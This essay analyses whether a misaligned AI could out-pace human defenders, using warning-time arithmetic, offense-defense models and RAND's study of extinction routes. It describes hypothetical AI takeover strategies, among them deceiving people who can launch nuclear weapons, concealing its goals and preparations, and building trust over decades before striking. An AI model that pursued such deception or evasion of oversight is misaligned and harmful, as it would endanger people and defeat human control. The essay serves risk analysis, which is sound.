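# Destroying versus rebuilding: attack speed, lead times and warning when the attacker is a misaligned AI

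## The dispute and the time intervals it turns on

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have long asked whether an AI system could turn against people and do large-scale physical harm, and part of that debate is about timing. Sabotage can wreck a power station within hours, and replacing it may take years, so an attacking AI would seem to have an advantage over anyone trying to protect and repair what people depend on. But an AI system is software, so it would need machines, weapons, laboratories or human helpers before it could damage anything, and if getting them took years, people might notice and stop it.

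The *speed claim* is that destroying is faster than rebuilding, which favours the attacker. The *warning claim* is that an AI attacker can acquire the physical means to attack only slowly, which gives defenders time to see the attack coming.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that exploiting existing weaknesses typically takes less coordination and planning than comprehensive defence. Their argument is about effort more than speed, but it lends some support to the speed claim. A forum post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, gives premises for the warning claim: an AI bent on killing everyone would first need robotic infrastructure about as large as the whole world economy, and hiding it could be difficult. A third position is that the AI would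 not have to build much, because people will already have built and connected what it needs. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has raised this possibility for robots, suggesting that a single software update may be enough to turn millions of them into bodies for AI-enabled adversaries.

### Misaligned AI, physical levers and lead times

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, use the word more broadly, to mean a tendency to act against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The narrower meaning excludes an AI that does harm because a user ordered it to. Misaligned goals can arise by accident. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect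 a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

An AI with a harmful goal can do physical damage only if it has a *physical lever*, which is anything through which it can change the material world, such as machines, weapons, laboratories, connected equipment, or people who do as it asks. Whether an AI has one depends largely on where people have put it to work. Bengio and colleagues emphasize the systems it interacts with, the channels through which it can affect the world, and the actions it is allowed to take. A customer-service chatbot and a program that runs part of a power grid might be equally capable, but only the grid program has a direct lever on the electricity supply.

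Some means of attack are much harder to obtain than others. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) points out that a laptop is enough to launch a cyberattack, whereas making a new biological weapon requires access to a laboratory and making a radiological one requires radioactive material.

*Lead time* is the time from the decision to obtain something to the day it works. When an attacker needs several things, its total wait depends on which of them it can work on at the same time. Suppose an AI needs a robot factory that takes 20 months and a laboratory that takes 14. It is ready after 20 months if it can start both on the same day, but after 34 months if robots from the factory have to build the laboratory.

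### Why a cost ratio is not a speed ratio

Discussions of attack and defence usually borrow the concept of the *offense-defense balance* from the study of war between states. It compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to stop it. Theorists in the 1970s split the idea into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, a state does better to attack or to wait to be attacked.

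Critics later objected that the concept had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann responded in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998) by defining the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender holds a province with $100 million of forces and an invader needs $300 million to take it, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour.

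Such a ratio applies only to a particular attacker, defender and aim. Taking a province requires different spending from taking the whole country, and an AI may have no interest in holding territory at all. The ratio also changes with the amount both sides spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, built simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, and found in both that growing investment favours the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high. In software, the attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, and a defender who has barely looked has probably missed many. But a program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who spends enough may find them all. Murphy and Stone object that many firms never spend enough to reach the point where growing investment favours the defender.

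None of these ratios includes time. Suppose an attacker spends $100 million over two years on a weapon, and the defender could neutralise it with a $10 million shield that takes three years to install. If both start at the same time, the defender spends a tenth as much, but the shield is ready a year after the weapon. A bigger budget might shorten the delay, but it might not if the cause is a queue at the only factory that makes the parts.

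Software updates show the same gap. Security patches usually cost little to obtain, but Murphy and Stone cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying updates within two weeks of release. They expect AI both to make attacks cheaper and to let attackers exploit flaws sooner. Companies would then need to fix flaws faster as well as spend more on security.

### The intervals and the two comparisons

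To put a clock on the dispute, one has to divide an attack, and the defence against it, into intervals.

| Interval | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | the attacker begins to acquire and position its means of attack | those means are ready |
| Warning time | defenders recognise the threat | the attacker's means are ready |
| Response time | defenders begin to decide on countermeasures | the countermeasures are in place |
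| Strike time | the first destructive act occurs | the damage is complete |
| Repair time | the damage is complete | service returns, or a new asset replaces the old one |

Repair time can mean the time until service is restored or the time until the damaged equipment is replaced. A utility may route electricity around a ruined substation within days but wait years for new equipment, so anyone citing a repair time has to specify which they mean.

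The speed claim compares strike time with repair time, while the warning claim compares warning time with response time. The two comparisons have no interval in common, so both claims can be true of the same attack. Suppose a strike would take one day and the damage would take 18 months to repair, roughly 550 times as long. Suppose too that the attacker needs 24 months to prepare, and that defenders recognise the threat after 6 months and need 15 months to respond. They have 18 months of warning and finish 3 months early, so the attack fails even though the speed claim is true of it.

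Conversely, an attack could come without warning but do damage that engineers repair in a week. The ratio of repair time to strike time mainly affects how much defenders lose if they miss the warning.

### The warning-time formula

The arithmetic behind the warning claim fits in two lines:

```
warning time = preparation time − delay before recognition
defence is in time if: warning time ≥ response time
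```

In an invented case, a misaligned AI needs 24 months to acquire and position its means of attack. Defenders recognise what is happening after 15 months, which leaves them 9 months of warning. Their countermeasures take 15 months to decide on and put in place, so they are ready 6 months too late.

Earlier recognition or a faster response can reverse the result. If defenders recognise the threat after 8 months instead of 15, they have 16 months of warning and finish a month early. They also finish a month early if recognition still comes at month 15 but the response takes only 8 months because the plans and equipment already exist. The last safe moment for recognition is the preparation time minus the response time, which is month 9 with the original 15-month response.

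A long preparation is not enough to support the warning claim. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes an AI that has no reason to hurry and gathers resources and trust over many years while people come to depend on it for infrastructure and security. If such an AI prepared for 20 years and defenders recognized the threat only 3 months before it finished, they would have less warning than in the 24-month case. Recognition here means that people with the power to respond believe the activity is a threat. If an engineer reports something puzzling in month 4 but nobody with authority believes it until month 15, recognition occurs in month 15.

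Even immediate detection may not give defenders enough time. If the attacker needs 12 months to prepare and the defenders need 15 to respond, defenders who recognise the threat on its first day still finish 3 months late. They can finish in time only if they start before there is any particular threat to recognise. The position that the means of attack will already be in place matters so much to the dispute because it implies a preparation time close to zero.

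The formula simplifies in at least two ways. It leaves out strike time, which hardly matters when the strike takes hours but could give defenders useful extra weeks against something that spreads slowly, such as a disease. It also treats the date of the attack as fixed. An attacker that learns in month 15 that it has been discovered may strike immediately with whatever it has instead of waiting until month 24, just as a state expecting war may prefer to attack first. The 9 months of warning are then an upper limit. But an attacker that strikes when only half prepared may be able to cause little more than a blackout.

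### Three outcomes that need different means

How long an AI would need to prepare depends on the outcome it wants, and writers on the subject often talk past one another because they assume different outcomes.

The mildest outcome is *temporary disruption*: the power fails or the ports close, but people remain in charge and repair the damage. An AI might need only one lever and the opportunity to use it. In *lasting loss of human control*, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is, in the words of Bengio and colleagues, "either extremely costly or impossible". To cause this, an AI must be able to keep defeating attempts at recovery. The third outcome is *extinction*, the death of every human being.

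Extinction is by far the hardest outcome to achieve. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer described his team's attempt to work out how an AI could cause it. The team judged that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team did not rule extinction out. It thought a combination of pathogens could be nearly 100% lethal, though the AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. It also calculated that a few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases would make the planet uninhabitable. But it concluded that the AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems that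 create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep operating without human support.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI would not have to kill everyone to win. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. Once an AI had control, it could bring about extinction by any method and over any length of time. The distinction is sound, and it means an AI could win with a less destructive attack, but the Rotterdam death toll is a poor measure of how much less. Germany already had an army inside the Netherlands, and the Dutch surrendered as much because of the force that could follow as because of the raid. An AI without comparable means of coercion or persuasion might kill 1,150 people and then face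 a furious population that still controlled the AI's electricity.

The RAND team's last condition, keeping going without people, requires a *self-sufficient AI*, meaning a set of AI systems, with their machines and industry, that could maintain and copy themselves if every human died. Ajeya Cotra, who proposed the concept, explains in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* that this would take factories, mines, chip plants and the robots to operate them all. An AI that killed its human workers before reaching that point would soon run short of power and spare parts. One route to self-sufficiency is an *industrial explosion*, meaning rapid growth in physical output once robots and factories can build more robots and factories without human labour. An AI whose only goal was control would need none of this as long as people kept working for it.

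Each outcome therefore has its own preparation time, and defenders who discover the threat too late to prevent one outcome may still be early enough to prevent another. Suppose an AI needs 2 months to prepare a blackout, 24 months to prepare a lasting seizure of control, and 120 months to become self-sufficient. Defenders recognise the threat in month 15 and need 15 months to respond, so their response is ready in month 30. That is too late to prevent the blackout and 6 months too late to prevent the seizure of control. They have 90 months to spare for preventing extinction, but they can't use those months if they lost control in month 24.

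## The case that destruction is faster than construction

People who claim that destruction is faster than construction usually argue from general features of the physical world rather than from any one war or power cut. They say that ordered things are easy to disorder, that stored energy is released faster than people can build a structure, that an attacker chooses where to strike, and that some weapons copy themselves. If these arguments are sound, they apply to almost any attacker, including a misaligned AI.

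### Order

Very few of the possible arrangements of a machine's parts produce a working machine. If ten components have to sit in one particular order, that order is one of 3,628,800. A random shuffle will therefore almost certainly break a working machine and almost certainly fail to repair a broken one.

Living things depend on order in the same way. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) compares a human life to a house of cards. Removing one card brings the house down, but keeping it up requires all or most of the cards to stay in place.

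Counting arrangements shows that a random change will probably do damage, but not that the damage takes long to undo, because a repairer doesn't search at random. If an intruder swaps two cables in a control cabinet, an engineer with a wiring diagram can swap them back about as quickly. An administrator with a backup can restore a deleted file in minutes. So the argument from order supports the claim that destruction is faster only if the attack destroys something that people then have to make again, or wipes out the knowledge of how the parts fitted together.

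Engineers also design systems so that a single failure matters less. If a plant has 100 components, each with a 99% chance of lasting the year, and stops when any one of them fails, it has a 37% chance of running all year. Giving every component an equally reliable spare that takes over at once raises that chance to 99%, provided the failures are independent of each other. A deliberate attacker can make components fail together. Against sabotage, spares mainly increase the number of things the attacker has to hit, and one attack may destroy both a component and its spare if they stand in the same room or run the same software.

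Safe failure modes also limit the damage by stopping a service before its equipment is destroyed, so repair may mean a restart instead of a replacement. A circuit breaker cuts the current before a fault burns out the equipment behind it, and a train's air brakes come on when the pressure drops. An AI that had taken over the control software could try to disable such protections first, though it couldn't disable purely mechanical ones through software.

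How long an attack takes also depends on the number of targets. Destroying one transformer may take seconds, but a large country has thousands. If an attacker destroys 10 a day and defenders replace 2 a day, a stock of 1,000 lasts 125 days. To destroy them all in one day, the attacker would need about a hundred times the capacity in position beforehand, so the faster strike would take much more preparation. An attacker could avoid some of that preparation if losing a few important transformers would bring down the rest of the network.

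### Whether harming is easier than benefiting

Persson and Savulescu use the house of cards in a wider argument about ethics. They believe technology has made mass killing so easy that humanity should look for biological ways to improve people's moral character. Their first premise is that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.

They give two main reasons. The first is that people have more opportunities to do great harm than to do equally great good. A driver could plough into a crowd on almost any day, but can save as many people only if that many are already in danger and the driver is in a position to help. The second is that killing someone is enough to remove all the good left in their life, whereas saving them today meets only one of the countless conditions they need to go on living. They say a superpower could end worthwhile life on Earth for ever with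 its nuclear weapons, but nobody could guarantee that such life continues for ever. The RAND team judged that some people would probably survive the launch of every warhead, which casts doubt on that example but not on the asymmetry.

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, rejects the claim that destruction is faster than construction. Persson and Savulescu had cited the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, in which a gunman killed 32 people in a couple of minutes, and claimed that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in the same time. Harris calls this absurd. He argues that anyone who raises the alarm in a burning school may save more, and that in December 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, helped stop a man from setting off a bomb on a flight carrying 290 people. Giving 32 children polio vaccine on sugar lumps is also quick. Vaccines took a long time to develop, but so did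 semi-automatic handguns. Harris concludes that generalisations about damage being quicker than repair don't help us judge how serious a danger is or whether a defence will work.

Persson and Savulescu reply that Schuringa could save those lives only because someone else had put them in danger. They also dispute the comparison with vaccines. The campaign that eradicated smallpox ran from 1967 to 1977 and had to reach every country. They think a coordinated release of the virus at major airports would kill as many people as the campaign saved, and much sooner. Even if everyone were immune to smallpox, an attacker could use Ebola instead, for which they knew of only an experimental vaccine that was impractical for civilians. Regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, which supports Harris's confidence in medicine, but this was eight years after Persson and Savulescu wrote, which supports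 their view that protection takes longer than attack.

Carter and Gordon do not treat the objection as decisive. In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, they list it among the notable criticisms of Persson and Savulescu, but describe the greater ease of causing irreversible devastation as relatively uncontroversial.

Harris is right that a rescue can be as quick as an attack. But the rescues all prevented harm rather than repairing it, so they don't affect the comparison between strike time and repair time. They are more relevant to the claim about warning. Schuringa succeeded because he was in the cabin and saw the smoke. The remark about handguns concerns preparation time. A gun and a vaccine both work quickly, but only after years of development.

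### Energy and sequence

Explosives, fuel tanks and dammed water release their stored energy soon after something triggers them. Construction is slower because much of the work has to be done in sequence. Builders lay foundations before they raise walls, and engineers can't test a plant until it is complete. If a plant needs six two-month stages, each of which has to wait for the one before, an owner who starts ten plants at once will have all ten after a year but none before then.

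Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, has argued that physics favours offence because it is fairly easy to release a lot of energy in a chosen place and very hard to build anything that can withstand a nuclear weapon. Herd added that the real dynamics are more complex and the outcome is unknown. In a comment on *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, by otto.barten and Martin (2025), Herd named nuclear weapons as the biggest risk to defend against, which makes sense if energy is the main worry.

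The comparison between a bomb and a wall ignores that defenders can spread their assets out, keep copies elsewhere, or stop the weapon from going off. It also leaves out the time needed to make the weapon. In *ASI existential risk*, a talk about the dangers of artificial superintelligence, Nielsen (2025) recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, thought there was a very simple way to make a bomb. Taylor's remarks prompted at least two people to develop plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material is so hard to get. A nuclear bomb releases its energy in a tiny fraction of a second, but an attacker who can't take over an existing one may spend years preparing it.

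An AI might also be able to use weapons that would kill a human attacker along with the victims, because it doesn't need an environment that people can live in. If it poisoned the air, humanity would have to spend enormous amounts on sealed shelters to survive, while the AI might spend very little on protecting itself. Such weapons give an AI more ways to attack, but they don't make any attack faster. Only a self-sufficient AI could use one and expect to outlast its victims, and it would still have to choose a weapon that didn't corrode or burn its own hardware.

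### Choice of target

An attacker chooses where and when to strike, while a defender has to protect everything that matters. otto.barten and Martin, in the essay Herd commented on, call this the "many-to-one" problem and think it explains why offence has often won. *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of dangerous AI, applies the same reasoning to software flaws. Corsi and colleagues think AI itself largely favours neither attack nor defence, but they expect the attacker's advantage to grow as people expose more systems to attack.

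How much this helps the attacker depends on what it has to achieve. Suppose a defender has five sites, and an attack on each one fails half the time, independently of the others. An attacker that tries all five wins 97% of the time if losing any one site would be fatal to the defender, but 3% of the time if it has to defeat all five.

A layered defence tries to put the attacker in the 3% position by making it get past several imperfect barriers in turn. otto.barten and Martin recommend this approach but warn that if an attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough to take over, the defences in every other domain are useless. They call this the single domain theorem. It is true almost by definition, so the important question is whether such a domain exists. Their most plausible candidate is an extremely deadly biological weapon. In ratings they call speculative, biology strongly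 favours offence, cybersecurity moderately favours it, and the balance in physical defence depends on context.

They also say that the law could slow the response. A defensive AI run by a police force might have to wait until the hostile AI broke a law, while the hostile AI could start stealing money and computing power on its first day.

An attacker that chooses its targets saves time because it can leave most things alone. But the choice doesn't determine how long a target takes to repair. A defender who knows which few sites are critical can also store spare parts for those sites first.

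### How the advantage changes with investment

Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* helps explain when the choice of target stops being an advantage. In their model of a ground invasion, the attacker can try to break through at several points along a front. The defender doesn't know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates as many troops as it can at a few points, but only a limited number can fight usefully in one place, and they must outnumber the defender's troops there to break through.

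Suppose there are 10 points, each with room for one unit of troops, and the attacker needs more than a two-to-one advantage. Each defending unit then stops two attacking units. If both sides have the same number of units, *x*, the attacker can fill *x* points, and at each one it meets *x*/10 of a unit. For whole numbers up to 5:

```
force that breaks through = x × (1 − 2x/10)
```

| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers getting through at each point attacked | Total force getting through |
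|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The two sides are equal in every row, but the result depends on how large their forces are. When forces are small, adding units to both sides helps the attacker because it can send more troops through the gaps. Once both sides have 5 units, the defender can stop the largest force that fits at whichever point is attacked, so surprise gives the attacker no advantage.

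The Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War, shows what can happen when a defender stops building too soon. The line didn't cover the Belgian border, and the German invasion plan took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence would plausibly have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

Their software model works in a similar way. If a program has 10 flaws and each side finds 5 of them at random, the attacker will know of 2.5 flaws, on average, that the defender missed. If each side finds 9, the average falls to 0.9, and if each finds all 10, it falls to zero. AI tools that search for flaws could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. They would help defenders sooner if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws.

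The shift towards defence isn't universal. One of the conditions that are together sufficient for it is that the defender can buy nearly complete protection for every possible point of attack, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this holds for missile defence. If every interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, then on average one missile gets through when 10 interceptors face 10 missiles, and 100 get through when 1,000 face 1,000, so hits increase as both sides spend more. Defensive drones might do better because they can hover around a target and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

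Their general model also has only one round, in which both sides use everything they have, so it can't represent a defender who gets stronger during the conflict. This is a serious limitation when the attacker is an AI. A defender might have only 2 units on the day of the attack when it would be safe with 5, and the 3 that arrive a year later would be too late to help.

### Agents that copy themselves

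Biological weapons may be the best argument that destruction is faster than construction. PauseAI contrasts a virus, which copies itself, with a vaccine, which people have to produce and distribute. Suppose an outbreak begins with 100 infections and doubles every three days. If nothing slowed it, it would reach about 105 million infections after 60 days. A factory making a million doses of vaccine a day would have made only 60 million by then, even if it had started on the first day with a working vaccine.

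Spreading a disease can also take much less knowledge than stopping it. Persson and Savulescu mention the colonial settlers who spread smallpox by handing out infected blankets, whereas protecting people from it required the discovery of a vaccine. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, could pose the same problem on a larger scale. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise them, and Nielsen reports that many researchers in the field have publicly abandoned the work. Nielsen argues more generally that a simple weapon need not have an equally simple defence.

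But an outbreak doesn't keep doubling forever. It slows as the virus runs out of people to infect, and it shrinks if each infected person passes the disease to fewer than one other on average. People can make it shrink by staying apart, even before there is a vaccine. Sixty days is also a long strike time compared with an explosion. Defenders who had missed every sign of preparation could still act during the attack, though a disease that spread without symptoms would use up some of that time.

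Defences can sometimes copy themselves too. Software patches are an example, though PauseAI notes that they can take months to reach every user. otto.barten and Martin mention vaccines that would spread from person to person, but are unsure whether these would be legal or whether the public would accept them. Much of the attacker's lead here therefore comes from not having to test anything or ask permission, and defenders could shorten it by doing some of the testing and getting some of the approvals in advance.

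A pathogen also fits poorly into the usual comparison of destruction and rebuilding, because it kills people but leaves power stations standing. The deaths would be permanent, but electricity service could return quickly if enough trained workers survived.

### The argument from history

Maxwell Tabarrok, a writer on economics and technology, argued in 2023 that the historical record doesn't show new technology regularly giving attackers a large advantage. War deaths per person varied widely from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though armies moved from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but hackers haven't taken over the internet. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, and Tabarrok saw no matching change in biological attacks.

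Tabarrok's tentative explanation was that attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to keep other hackers out. In a later essay, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, Tabarrok added that defenders adapt and can afford to spend more when they have more to lose. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would buy any effective protection that cost less than the carrier. Accurate rifles made it easier to shoot a president from half a kilometre away, and the Secret Service responded with an armoured car and bulletproof glass.

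Critics of the data argue that war deaths are a poor measure of the offense-defense balance, since the First World War was notorious for strong defences and still killed people on an enormous scale. They also note that the death rate has swung between roughly 1 and 100 per 100,000 people a year, which looks mild only because the chart uses a logarithmic scale. And people put valuable things online partly because modern encryption protects them, so if the balance had moved against defenders, there might have been less online to steal.

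Even with perfect data, wars between humans would be a poor guide to an attack by an AI. If a society loses everything during a brief period of enemy superiority, as many conquered peoples have, it doesn't help that the balance recovers a century later. An AI might not have to defend itself against its own weapons if they harmed only living things, so Tabarrok's point that attackers are also defenders might not apply. There is also a selection effect, because humans can only study histories in which humans survived.

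The argument about adaptation is stronger, but it depends on defenders having time to adapt. In Tabarrok's example, the navy saves its carrier only if the protection arrives before the drones do. A commenter on *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* replied that rivals tend to stay in balance when conditions change slowly compared with their ability to adapt, and that a large, rapid change can let one side win outright. Nielsen makes a similar point about society's habit of allowing new technology and dealing with problems as they appear. This has worked for thousands of innovations, but it requires problems to arrive gradually enough for institutions to respond. Even experts can misjudge whether they will. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

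Tabarrok's evidence is still a good reason to doubt that a new weapon will be decisive just because it is cheap or powerful. But we can't use it to estimate how much time defenders would have to adapt to an AI, which matters most here.

### What the arguments leave open

The theory suggests that an attacker with its weapons already in place can usually wreck a complex asset faster than anyone can build a new one, because the attacker doesn't have to follow the steps of construction. It doesn't establish how much faster, or whether the same is true of a whole country's infrastructure.

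Those questions need measurements, because two power grids could fit all the arguments equally well, yet one might be running again in a week while the other waited two years for parts. That would depend on how many transformers the attacker reached, how badly it damaged them, and how many spares the owners had. For a disease, the outcome would depend on how fast the infection spread and how soon people changed their behaviour. The attacker's preparation time also needs measuring, since an AI that had to build its own weapons would face the same slow sequence of steps as the people repairing the damage.

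## The case that an AI attacker would have to build first

Supporters of the warning claim can accept that the final strike would be fast. They argue that software can't burn or infect anything by itself, so an AI attacker would first have to make or acquire the physical means to do so. They expect this preparation to take up nearly all of the attack's total time. An intercontinental missile, for example, reaches its target in about half an hour, but the country that launches it has spent years building the missile, the warhead and the silo.

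Software can steal information without anyone first building a factory or laboratory. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* describes an attacker who gave tasks to AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI and left them to work out the steps. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the attack compromised about 400 million records held by Mexican government agencies. But to kill people with the same access, the models would have had to find dangerous equipment connected to the agencies' computers, or get someone to use the data to cause harm.

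The argument still works if the AI is extremely clever. A misaligned AI that thinks as well as the best engineers and a thousand times faster could design a factory in an afternoon, but it would then have to wait for a site, machine tools and an electricity connection. If design would have taken one year of a five-year project, the project still takes four years. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence will exist, and argues that any path from there to extinction has checkpoints that people could treat as red flags.

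### How the RAND team tested the idea

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published at RAND in May 2025, is the most thorough attempt to work out what an AI would need to cause human extinction. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. The team analysed how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, which are commonly regarded as existential risks.

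A hypothesis of this kind is hard to refute. One convincing scenario would refute it, but the team could fail to find one either because an AI couldn't cause extinction or because three people couldn't think of the method. The result is therefore better evidence about the three threats than about AI in general.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes three routes to nuclear war that the team considered. A government might put AI into the chain of decisions that leads to a launch. An AI might deceive the people who have authority to launch, either with messages about an enemy's intentions or with false technical data. Or it might take control of the weapons without permission, most likely through computer networks. The study found that strict safeguards prevent an AI from causing a launch "at present", but that this could change if governments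 brought AI into the decision chain. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) also reports the "at present" qualification.

The team ruled out extinction mainly for physical reasons. People are too numerous and too spread out for the warheads to hit them all. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

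This reasoning does little to support the claim about warning. States have already built the warheads, so an AI would have to gain access to them or deceive someone who has access, and neither requires building anything. Humanity is protected in this scenario because the weapons can do only limited damage. An AI that only wanted to wreck several countries might not have to wait long.

The pathogen scenario involves more preparation. An AI would have to obtain a pathogen, turn it into a weapon and release it, then find and kill the communities that had cut themselves off. The team thought the AI would need either human helpers or robots capable of general physical work. In one version the AI uses drones, but once enough people have died, the infrastructure it runs on "would almost certainly shut down". The team also noted that a less lethal disease might be enough if nuclear strikes followed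 it. They could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out.

Geoengineering, here meaning deliberately heating the planet with industrial gases, came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The study calls it a true extinction threat, though the team was unsure what AI would contribute. It would take a few hundred megatons of gas, less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year. An AI would have to organise the manufacturing while hiding its purpose, its activity and the effects on the atmosphere.

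Some invented numbers illustrate the scale. If the attacker needs 300 million tonnes and a big plant makes 100,000 tonnes a year, 300 plants would take ten years. Finishing in one year would take 3,000 plants. A faster attack needs more plants, so the attacker can't keep its preparations both short and small.

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon concluded that extinction threats would develop slowly enough for people to notice them. This is most plausible for geoengineering and less so for a deception that ends in a nuclear launch, which might leave no trace except a few false messages.

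### The four requirements as indicators

People could watch for AI systems that come close to having all four capabilities that the team thought an AI would need to cause extinction: the objective of causing it, control of physical systems, persuasion and concealment, and survival without human maintainers.

Some of the four would be much easier to observe than others. An AI that could maintain itself without people would need robots, power plants and workshops, and it is hard to imagine these going unseen. But they might not raise suspicion, because companies will want automated workshops for ordinary reasons. Control over physical systems also leaves records, since somebody has to connect the AI and give it permissions. Developers can test how persuasive a model is before they release it. The objective is the hardest to observe, and a capable AI that had it would have a strong reason to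 hide it.

Vermeer considers it plausible that someone will create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and notes that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have observed AI that can scheme and deceive. Vermeer still opposes shutting down AI development, because people greatly value its likely benefits, and instead recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. Having fewer weapons and restricting the gases would leave an attacker with more to build for itself, while better surveillance would help people recognize an attack sooner.

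In 2026 Vermeer called predictions of extinction by AI "prophecies", arguing that they all rely on critical assumptions that nobody can test. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), which quotes the remark, also says that the RAND team thought extinction threats should probably be ruled out. Vermeer's own account makes no claim that strong, and calls it "not absurd" to say that AI could kill everyone. Vermeer's objection also applies to reassuring forecasts, which rely on untestable assumptions too, such as how many people would survive a nuclear winter.

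### Whether thought can replace experiments

In many stories of a sudden takeover, an AI doesn't need the plants and robots because it invents something better, usually *nanotechnology* in its most ambitious form. This means machines about the size of large molecules that could assemble other objects, including copies of themselves, with atomic precision. The AI would design the first machine on a computer, order the ingredients from a commercial supplier and get a person to combine them. If that worked on the first attempt, preparation could take a few weeks.

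The main objection is that inventors of physical things have nearly always had to learn by trial and error. Existing knowledge isn't enough to predict how an untried material or organism will behave, so someone has to make it, see it fail and try again. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, makes this argument about viruses in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Xing compares designing a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece can bring down the whole model, and adds that drug design would be very easy if this weren't true.

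Covid vaccines show that design can take up a small share of development time. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Testing and manufacturing took up most of the months between. Researchers had also already spent about three decades on the underlying technique. An attacker could skip the safety trials, but it would still want to know whether its weapon worked, because a failed attack could expose the attacker.

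A simple model separates the two things that an AI might speed up. Suppose an invention needs a number of rounds of testing, one after another, and each round consists of some thinking followed by a physical test:

```
development time = rounds × (thinking time per round + testing time per round)
```

| Developer | Rounds | Thinking per round | Testing per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 100 | 1 week | 2 weeks | 300 weeks |
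| AI that thinks instantly | 100 | none | 2 weeks | 200 weeks |
| AI that also learns more from each test | 20 | none | 2 weeks | 40 weeks |
| AI that also has faster laboratories | 20 | none | 1 week | 20 weeks |

The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Thinking infinitely fast saves only the thinking time, which is a third of the total here, while needing fewer rounds saves far more. The disagreement about nanotechnology is therefore about the second column. Sceptics think an AI would need many rounds however intelligent it was. Others reply that a much better scientist would learn more from each result and replace most of the tests with a good simulation.

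Some cases favour the reply. Finding the shape of a single protein used to take a laboratory months or years. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts shapes by computation, and by 2022 the company had published predictions for about 200 million proteins. But AlphaFold made new experiments unnecessary by learning from the results of old ones, more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out over roughly fifty years. An AI could not do this to the same extent for molecular factories, because nobody has built any. Living cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, but we can't learn from them how many failures an inventor would go through before making an artificial one.

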